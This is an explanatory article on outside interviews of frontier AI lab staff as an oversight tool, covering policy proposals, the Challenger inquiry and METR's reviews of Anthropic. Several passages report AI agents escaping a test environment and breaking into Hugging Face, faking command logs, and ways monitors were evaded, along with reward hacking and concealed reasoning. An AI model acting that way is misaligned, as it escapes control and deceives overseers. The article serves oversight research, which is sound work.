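# Confidential recurring interviews with frontier AI lab staff as a monitoring tool

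## What a staff interview programme is and where the proposal comes from

In a staff interview programme, an outside body questions a company's employees in confidence and at regular intervals. Since 2024, AI policy researchers have proposed one for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The aim would be to learn how these companies handle risk in practice: what their newest models can do, which safety procedures staff follow and which they skip, and what worries them. Bank and nuclear supervisors already question staff routinely. Outsiders have held small numbers of interviews at AI companies for particular reviews, but no public record shows a full programme in operation.

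### The parts of a programme

The interviewing body is the outside organisation that asks the questions. It might be a regulator, a government institute or an independent evaluator. The choice matters because the body's legal powers determine whether a company can refuse it access.

The staff who answer are called respondents. Some of them will know about any given problem, but most will not. A knower is someone who knows about the problem, whether or not they would admit it, and the disclosure probability is the chance that a knower reveals the problem when interviewed. Interviews with two hundred people can still fail to uncover a problem if they include no knowers or if the knowers keep quiet.

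In a structured interview, every respondent gets the same questions in the same order, so the interviewer can compare answers between respondents and from quarter to quarter. A semi-structured interview also starts from a list of questions, but the interviewer can follow up on something unexpected. The proposals for AI companies mostly call for semi-structured interviews.

A face-to-face interview can be confidential but not anonymous, because the interviewer knows who gave each answer. Respondents have to trust the interviewing body to keep that secret, mainly from their employer. A manager may well know that an engineer was interviewed, but must not learn what the engineer said, including any detail that only that engineer could have supplied.

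A staff interview programme differs from a study in that it repeats its interviews. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) drew on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with each participant, held in August and September 2025. The participants included at least seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left one. So lab staff will talk to outsiders about sensitive subjects, at least when promised anonymity. But there was only one round, and the questions dealt largely with forecasts and policy, which are easier to discuss than an employer's conduct. Repeated interviews can show how answers change over time. And if everyone on a team is interviewed, taking part doesn't mark anyone out as a complainer.

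The last part is the recipient of the results, which might be a government agency, the company's board, the public or a mix of these. A sensible respondent will want to know which before saying much.

### Whistleblowing, surveys, audits and investigations

Whistleblowing draws on the same knowledge, but the employee has to initiate it. He or she must decide that the matter is serious enough, work out whom to tell, and accept the risk of telling them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary company where a few employees expect the leadership to let a powerful new system carry out research on its own, with consequences for national security. These employees would make useful whistleblowers, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. Scheduled interviews would spare them from having to decide whether the matter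 is serious enough to report, though speaking up would still carry a risk.

A company's own staff survey may include very similar questions, but the company writes them, holds the answers and chooses what to pass on. An audit of documents lets outsiders see for themselves, but only what somebody wrote down. An assurance checklist, which is a list of statements about a model or process that the company confirms in writing, has the same limit.

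An interview programme, unlike a criminal investigation, starts without any suspicion of wrongdoing, and most of what interviewers hear will be unremarkable. Criminal investigators are looking for someone to charge with a suspected offence. They can often compel testimony, and a prudent employee brings a lawyer. The difference matters for candour because people speak differently when they think they are giving evidence.

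### The 2024 proposal

Outsiders were collecting the views of lab staff before anyone proposed doing it regularly. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report for the US State Department that relayed safety worries from workers at leading AI companies. Gladstone AI, the firm that wrote the report, had talked to researchers at the frontier labs. Its co-author Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media in *Avoiding extinction* that the labs were under heavy pressure to speed up and were increasingly hiring people more interested in capabilities than in risks. He also said that many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach. Readers of the report had little way to check how widespread such views were or whether they changed over the following year.

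The proposal for regular interviews followed within months, in *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (2024) by Akash Wasil, Lukas Berglund and three colleagues, which later authors cite for the idea. In the shorter version in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which shares two of its authors, a government agency would interview researchers at the top three to five model developers, perhaps monthly. It would ask about the most impressive capabilities of current models, how much AI is speeding up research and development, which capabilities are most worrying for national security, and the company's safety plans and safety culture. Wasil and colleagues suggest the US AI Safety Institute (which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as the interviewer. They point to nuclear security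 and aviation, where auditors already hold similar interviews.

They argue that timing matters because researchers who work on a frontier system are often the first to see an unexpected capability or a warning sign. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, made developers of the most powerful models report planned training, security measures and the results of safety tests. It did not require a developer to report something alarming that it noticed midway through development, outside any formal test. A monthly conversation with staff might bring such a discovery out.

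In one of their scenarios, a company plans to publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Its scientists disagree about whether the safeguards will stop the model from helping with biological weapons, and the executives side with the scientists who are less worried. Nobody outside the company hears of the disagreement. Within months of the release, users find a cheap way round the safeguards, and by then no one can recall the weights. Officials could have learned from interviews before the release that the company's own experts were divided.

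The case for interviews is based on illustrative scenarios from Wasil and colleagues and on analogies with other industries. They list interviews as a way to detect a loss of control over an AI system and the biological-weapons danger. In a third scenario, where a foreign state steals a model's weights, they rely on intelligence work instead. Interviews also cover only the first of their three stages of emergency preparedness. Someone must still pass the warning to an official who understands it, and that official must be able to act. They therefore also propose a hotline with trained staff, a preparedness office, and resident inspectors who would sit in on company meetings and conduct their own interviews.

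### Interviews as a check on AI treaties

Researchers who study how countries could verify each other's compliance with international AI agreements took up the idea almost at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, and interviews come up twice.

The paper first suggests staff interviews as a way to address a weakness in whistleblowing. Rewards and secure reporting channels achieve little if a determined violator physically or digitally cuts its employees off from the verifying authority. Regular in-person communication, for example through semi-structured interviews, would keep employees in contact with the authority. The paper credits this suggestion to Mauricio Baker, a researcher who was then preparing his own report. It also includes interviews in visits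 to AI developers, during which inspectors would review code, check whether the developer was honouring the commitments in its safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough), and ask key personnel about security concerns.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more enthusiastic. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research and development, but interviews need none, and they rated interviews highly feasible within a year. They also valued the range of things interviews can cover. A technical check can usually confirm only a narrow claim, such as how much computing power a data centre used, whereas staff can say whether a company is living up to a loosely worded safety commitment. Staff can also report on secret models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test. However, Scher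 and Thiergart call their feasibility estimates rough, and they assume governments with a strong political will to cooperate. Without that will, countries might refuse to admit interviewers even if the method is technically ready.

Baker's report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), draws the clearest distinction between whistleblowing and interviews. A whistleblower reports a violation on purpose, while an interviewee may reveal one by accident, through a slip, an inconsistency or an answer that conflicts with a colleague's. On this view, interviews can work even with staff who would rather protect their employer, and they would work better if lie detection became more reliable than it is now.

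This is quite different from the 2024 proposal, in which the agency mostly hopes for willing informants. The two aims conflict, because an interviewer who tries to catch people off guard will find it harder to win their trust the next month. A respondent who reveals something by accident also hasn't chosen to take the risk that follows.

Interviews might expose sensitive information, so the report proposes limiting the questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree beforehand. That may suit a treaty with a few precise rules, but it suits general monitoring less well, because the questions Wasil and Smith's group wanted to ask, about surprising capabilities or safety culture, are deliberately open-ended. A whistleblower programme can run without the consent of the party under inspection, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes clear that regular interviews need it. Baker's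 proposal to use interviews to address the weaknesses of whistleblowing therefore works least well against the violators who most need monitoring.

### The setting in late 2026

By late 2026 some of that consent existed for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators review a company with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to host such evaluators permanently and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether companies follow safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic gave the team's six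 members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators.

Anthropic had by then also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not by itself guarantee staff interviews, because an auditor can do a good deal of work using only documents and test results. Whether an auditor also interviews staff depends on the terms it agrees with the company.

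The clearest cases so far of real access to staff both involve METR and Anthropic. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report from the company, using internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The 2026 work went further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This differs greatly from a monthly round of questions on risk, but it shows a frontier lab letting outsiders question its staff and publish conclusions.

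The terms of publication matter as much as the access. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto METR's reports. Anthropic did have a contractual right to redact material before publication, which for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the removals.

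### Who could hold the interviews

An independent nonprofit such as METR brings expertise that few government bodies can match, but it can work only with the lab's permission. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff.

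Part of this is hard to answer. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the 2026 assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. But rules about money don't cover friendships. A body with no legal power can still embarrass a company, however. METR's open statement about the redactions, made after Gyges wrote, is a modest example.

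Wasil and Smith's group had in mind a government institute as the interviewer. Such an institute is closer to officials who could act on a warning, and it doesn't have to rely on the companies for income. But these institutes have mostly depended on the companies' goodwill too. Wasil and colleagues noted that in 2024 companies' sharing of model access with the American and British institutes was entirely voluntary, and nothing suggests that companies would have given access to staff more readily. A company that dislikes the questions can stop making staff available.

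Only a regulator with statutory powers could force a company to admit interviewers and penalise it for obstruction. Even then, employees ordered to attend could still say very little. The regulator would also need interviewers who could understand the answers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn that inspecting an AI developer requires highly specialised knowledge and may put proprietary research at risk. A legislature could address some of these problems by giving the regulator the right of entry and letting it borrow interviewers from the nonprofits.

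## What staff can reveal that documents cannot

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sorts the evidence available to an outside reviewer into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who is responsible for what. Procedural sources, such as process descriptions and approval emails, show how work should be done and some of what was done. Technical sources are the models, logs and monitoring systems. Staff interviews belong to the operational tier, along with meetings, internal messages and walkthroughs in which a reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish.

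They argue that a reviewer who stops at the procedural tier misses the company's culture, unwritten norms and tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but never write down. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the same tiers to a company's own auditors. Without operational evidence, an auditor can confirm that a safety control exists and is sensibly designed, but not that staff use it. They cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which inspectors found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

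### Six kinds of unwritten knowledge

The table sorts this unwritten knowledge into six kinds. The questions are illustrations, and only the last one adapts a published proposal.

| What staff may know | A question to ask at a frontier lab | A document that would miss the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Workarounds of a written rule | When did you last give an AI agent more access than the policy allows, and why? | The access policy |
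| Near misses that nobody logged | What almost went wrong last month that nobody filed as an incident? | The incident log |
| Doubts raised and dropped | What worry did you or a colleague raise before the last release that went nowhere? | The signed release decision |
| Pressure over deadlines | Which safety test would you have run for longer if you'd had two more weeks? | The evaluation report, which covers only the tests that staff ran |
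| Disagreement behind an agreed text | The risk report calls this risk "very low". What probability would you put on it? | The published risk report |
| Forecasts of when a safeguard will fail | Will today's methods for keeping models under control still work in six months? | The safety framework, which describes today's methods |

Documents omit some of what staff know, for several reasons. An engineer who skips a slow approval step has little reason to record it, since that would mean admitting to a workaround. Staff log a near miss only if someone decides that it counts as one. Those who see AI agents overstep harmlessly every week may stop thinking of it as an event. If a manager answers someone's doubt in the corridor, the record of the release decision won't mention it. The only sign of deadline pressure in the documents may be that a test wasn't run.

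When several people have to sign one conclusion, the document doesn't show where they disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, illustrates how much such a conclusion can depend on judgment. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its model, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. An interviewer could ask each of the 16 how sure they were.

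An evaluator can also know more than it publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The companies could then remove non-public details from the report, and some interesting supporting material was removed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central.

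### How Feynman found the gap at NASA

The best-known case of staff knowledge that never reached the top is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

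Feynman (1987) later described in a lecture how he got some of these figures. He wanted to know whether engineers and managers disagreed only about the boosters or about other parts of the shuttle too. So he went to the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA site responsible for the main engines, and asked to talk to a couple of engineers with no managers around. The next morning he found engineers, managers and a 123-page book of slides that staff had put together overnight. After two hours they had covered 20 pages. He then asked whether the two groups saw the engines differently. A middle manager named Lovingood said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer.

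Feynman asked everyone to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, and listed the studies and checks used to judge reliability. Feynman pointed out that this explained how he had reached his confidence but not what it was. Lovingood then put his confidence at 100 percent, corrected that to slightly less and, when pressed on how much less, said 1 in 100,000, which was 500 times lower than the engineers' estimate.

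The slips of paper probably worked where the direct question had failed because everyone answered the same question, separately, and with a number. Engineers and managers could all have agreed that the engines were "highly reliable" without noticing that they meant different things. Feynman also kept pressing after the first evasive answer. But the exercise was not confidential, since the managers stayed in the room and Feynman showed Lovingood what the others had written. The engineers spoke up anyway, but they were talking to a presidential commissioner after a fatal accident, and an interviewer on a routine visit can't count on the same candor.

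The engineers also disagreed with each other more than the story suggests. In the appendix, the Marshall engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, closer to the NASA managers' figure than to Marshall's. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Working close to the hardware did not guarantee a pessimistic view, and an interviewer who had visited only Rocketdyne would have found a much smaller gap between engineers and managers.

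The shuttle's later history supports the engineers' view of the overall risk. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engine figures are harder to judge because the engines caused neither loss. Even if the risk of an engine disaster was 1 in 200 per flight, the chance of having none in 135 flights was about 50%.

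### Why the gap didn't show on paper

NASA's files did contain the warning signs. Records of the Flight Readiness Reviews held before each launch described hot gas eroding the O-rings on earlier flights. Officials treated the success of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

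He found the same habit in the engine records. When turbine blades cracked, officials stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that had broken completely. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Anyone who read only the certificates would have missed how far the standard had moved, because the engines kept meeting it.

The engineers' odds of 1 in 200 had no obvious place in these papers, so nobody had to explain why they differed from the figure of 1 in 100,000. A NASA safety analysis from 1985 argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". It contrasted the engineering judgment used in crewed programmes with the numerical probabilities used elsewhere.

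Some engineers wrote letters warning about the O-ring seals, with phrases such as "RED ALERT", but nothing happened. One page of a NASA briefing recommended action on the seals as soon as possible and, a few lines later, said it was safe to keep flying. A patient reader could therefore have found the problem in the files, but Feynman found it much faster by talking to engineers. He spent a day with them at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California before he left for Washington, and the second line of his notes mentions scorched O-rings. Senior NASA officials told the commission that they had known nothing about the seal problem.

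Written reporting failed in a more ordinary way at the Kennedy Space Center, where crews assembled the boosters. The man in charge told Feynman that he had reprimanded workers for exceeding the pressure limit on a machine that squeezed used booster sections back into a round shape. The foreman had never heard of a reprimand. The crew had followed the manual, which mistakenly told them to tighten a nut after reaching the limit, raising the pressure further. NASA later corrected the instruction. The workers had noticed plenty of other problems, but they had to report them in writing, and many weren't good at writing memos.

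Feynman found no such gap in the shuttle's flight software group, which communicated well with its managers and had kept its standards. A separate team tested each new version as a sceptical customer would and treated any error as very serious.

### Staff, systems and documents compared

Unlike at NASA, much of what matters at a frontier lab happens inside software, which evaluators can test directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, compares three ways for evaluators inside a company to gather evidence: access to its infrastructure, staff and documents.

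Infrastructure access lets evaluators try to break a safeguard instead of relying on the company's account of it. They can also trace a harmful action through the system, checking whether a monitor covers it and whether a person reviews the alert. However, this access exposes some of the company's most valuable secrets, and live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt work. Documents let evaluators check the company's claims, such as whether a monitor's reported success came from tests with weak attacks. They also help evaluators decide whom to interview. The company's lawyers may be reluctant to share documents because a court could later order the evaluator to hand them over. Written answers can also be wrong. One checklist response in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic later needed correcting.

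Access to staff includes interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messaging channels. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reveal undocumented practices and gaps that staff see in the safeguards. Evaluators can compare the official account with what individuals have experienced, which makes them more confident that the company isn't withholding something important. They can also follow up on a surprise straight away. In an interview with METR, an Anthropic employee said that the company's main defence against reward hacking was to strengthen its training environments. (Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task.) METR might not have learned from a list of the company's defences which one staff relied on most.

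Interviews take staff time and reduce the company's control over what employees disclose. An employee may reveal trade secrets or matters outside the agreed scope, including worries they have never raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list such disclosures among the challenges of handling information. Unraised worries are much of what an interview programme is meant to find, so the company and the interviewer may want different things from the same conversation. Staff may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see.

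The paper recommends combining all three kinds of evidence, mainly so that evaluators can check one against another. Its case for talking to staff rests on reasoning and a few early examples. Nobody has yet measured how many problems interviews would find that the other two would miss.

### Asking when a safeguard will stop working

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators ask technical staff whether they expect today's alignment techniques to still work in three months, six months and a year. These are the methods developers use to make a model pursue the goals they intend. If staff expect a technique to fail, evaluators would ask whether a replacement is likely to be ready in time.

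Evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but the people who train models can make forecasts about it, having at least seen how quickly earlier techniques stopped working. In a quarterly programme, interviewers could check three-month forecasts at the next round and learn whose forecasts deserve weight. A sudden drop in confidence across a whole team would be worth investigating even if nobody could say exactly what would fail.

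These forecasts would still be guesses, and insiders have guessed badly before. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research recalls that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was also much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies.

### How much staff know

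To estimate the insiders' advantage, Shlegeris asked himself how far into the future he would have to see for that to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier AI company. His answer was about two and a half months. Company staff he asked informally gave a similar median, but he says he isn't very sure of the figure. He already hears a lot of industry gossip and often talks to researchers at these companies, so a government official without those contacts would presumably learn more from staff interviews than he would.

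He thinks insiders' biggest advantage is knowing how companies train models to be safe, what problems come up and how staff deal with them. Insiders also know how colleagues react to signs of misalignment and whether they are likely to decide well under pressure, which outsiders find hard to judge even though it isn't strictly secret. Early knowledge of new capabilities matters less than it used to. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. If he is right, interviewers should spend less time on the most impressive capabilities, which came first in the 2024 proposal, and more on safety practices and decisions.

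No single employee knows everything, because companies restrict some information to particular teams. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. But only a few people know much of what remains, so most engineers could honestly report no concerns about a project because they have never heard of it.

Staff also fill gaps in their knowledge with rumours, including some about other companies, and some of these rumours are wrong. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about its method for training models to reason step by step. An interviewer therefore needs to ask whether the respondent saw something or heard about it, and from whom, because several engineers repeating the same story count as one source.

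A bigger problem is that, as AI agents do more of the research, there may be no human witness. Charnock and colleagues warn that fewer people will be checking automated researchers' work, and that a misaligned one could pass its flaws on to the models it helps build. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, METR and Redwood Research had to examine roughly 1,300 transcripts of agent activity and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than any employee could have recounted from memory. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

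Staff can still say what they told the agents to do, how much of the output they read and what they approved without reading. Those answers could become more useful as automation spreads, because they show how much human oversight remains. Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to grow again if one company uses AI to pull ahead and then delays its releases. Interviews might then matter more to outsiders, even as each respondent understands less of what the company's systems are doing.

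### When a log or a test is better

Testing a safeguard is usually a better way to find out whether it works than interviewing staff. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. By changing a single setting, the tester could make an agent's activity look as though it came from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and so escape monitoring. A bug also left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, unmonitored. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors. Nobody had known about several of these weaknesses, so even perfectly candid interviews would not have revealed them.

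Logs are better than interviews for establishing when something happened, how often and how much. People misremember dates and counts, and an engineer may sincerely believe that a monitor was running when it wasn't. But logs also need checking. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques to fake the record of their commands.

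A company's overall monitoring figure can look reassuring even when there is a serious gap. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which the models escaped. An interviewer might have learned this by asking the people running those tests what was exempt from monitoring and why, though only a check of the system could have confirmed it.

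Managers can also accurately describe good policies while the technical work goes undone. After the credit bureau Equifax suffered a huge data breach in 2017, investigators found that it had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but staff had left known software flaws unpatched. Gomez and colleagues use the case to argue that a review of governance, which relies mainly on interviews and documents, can't show that technical controls work.

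Feynman's most famous finding took both a conversation and a test. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, phoned to ask him what cold does to rubber seals. Feynman asked NASA, where managers passed the question down the hierarchy in a series of memos. The papers he got back described how the rubber recovers over hours after being squeezed for two hours, but in flight it had to spring back within a fraction of a second. So at a public meeting he squeezed a piece of O-ring from a NASA model in a clamp, put it in a glass of ice water, and showed that it did not spring back when he released the clamp.

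## Interviews and staff surveys tried at AI companies

Evaluators have questioned staff at AI companies only a few times, and almost all of the public record comes from METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic has also surveyed its own employees, mostly about how much of their work its models can do. These efforts were small and mostly dealt with model abilities, and few covered whether staff follow safety rules.

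### One interview to check the company's answers

In mid-2025, METR asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist as part of its evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But a checklist's reliability depends on the honesty and knowledge of the person who fills it in.

METR tried to check such answers when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, beginning on August 20, 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR again used a checklist, this time of the assumptions its assessment would depend on, and published it in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One item was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform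 at any point in training. Another was that METR knew about every surprising feature that would substantially affect the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's answers are not public.

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen them, to look for misrepresentations. Anthropic put out an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. It also let METR contact volunteers and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one conversations. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review in late October. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers.

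A single interview rules out very little, and a volunteer may differ from colleagues who didn't volunteer. The design was still sensible, because an employee who hasn't read the official answer can't repeat it, and private scheduling makes it harder for managers to work out who took part.

METR had also asked Anthropic to make the checklist available internally, so that employees could review what their employer had told METR and object to any false answers. But once employees had read the checklist, METR could no longer interview them blind. Holding the interviews before circulating the answers would avoid this conflict.

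### The answer Anthropic corrected

METR's review turned up an answer that needed correcting, but METR found it through written follow-up, separate from the interview. The answer concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it responds. Monitors can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for writing such things down may learn to leave them out and behave just as badly. METR therefore needed to know how much such pressure Anthropic had applied.

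Anthropic first indicated that the amount of pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction contributed to one of METR's main disagreements with Anthropic. METR argued that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, so clean-looking reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic had suggested. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low.

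METR does not say whether the interview took place before or after this correction, or whether training pressure came up. Comparing an employee's answers with the company's can catch a company that misrepresents what its staff know. It works less well when nobody has looked into the matter, because the employee and the company may agree only because they have made the same mistake.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risk. Interviews could test how reassuring that answer is, since an employee may have had a concern and never reported it. METR urged Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. This would make a claim to have found nothing alarming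 more convincing, because reviewers could see how hard the company had looked.

### A questionnaire for four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR used a questionnaire in February and March 2026 to ask Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI what their internal models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI agents, and how fast they were progressing. The companies answered as organisations, so METR couldn't compare one employee's account with another's.

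METR could compare some answers with its own tests of the companies' internal models, whose raw chain of thought it could read. It sorted the evidence by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Testing a model can show a good deal about its means and motive, but opportunity depends on the company's safeguards, and there METR probably relied more on what the companies told it. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

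METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. A regular interview programme would need a similar schedule. METR put the same questions to four companies but deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, partly to preserve its working relationships.

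### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about its model Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that five of the 16 had initially chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five by direct message. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic disclosed the five answers in the system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and safety. One of the five never directly answered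 the question in the follow-up, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

Anthropic also followed up only with the respondents whose answers implied more risk, although some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" might have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a much harder threshold. Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong here, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

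METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. All 16 respondents could have chosen "unlikely" while believing the chance was 40%, so even a unanimous answer would be poor support for a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents write in their own percentage. The write-in option is similar to Feynman's method at Marshall, where he had people write their estimates on slips of paper.

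The survey's wording may also have nudged respondents. The introduction told them that the survey was a main input into deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of the levels Anthropic uses to set how strict its safeguards must be. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing, the follow-up messages and the small sample minor issues. The issues it rated as significant were the coarse answer options and staff's doubtful ability to judge such things accurately.

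METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its view on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-up, and METR wrote its updated review expecting Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer. For Claude Mythos, a more capable model, Anthropic reported results from a larger sample, a Slack poll of 130 people.

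By August 2026 Anthropic and METR were arguing about a different quantity, how much AI had sped up the company's research. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" doubled the speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just under a factor of two and Anthropic called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In the spring, METR had advised Anthropic to report more indicators of this sort, which don't depend on 16 people interpreting a question in the same way, though METR and Anthropic could still disagree about how to describe the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models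 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### What fifteen interviews added

Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and talk to staff between August and October 2026, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how far AI was responsible. The roughly 15 interviews were a small part of the evidence. METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, forecasts of a future model's performance and Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup, according to a list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

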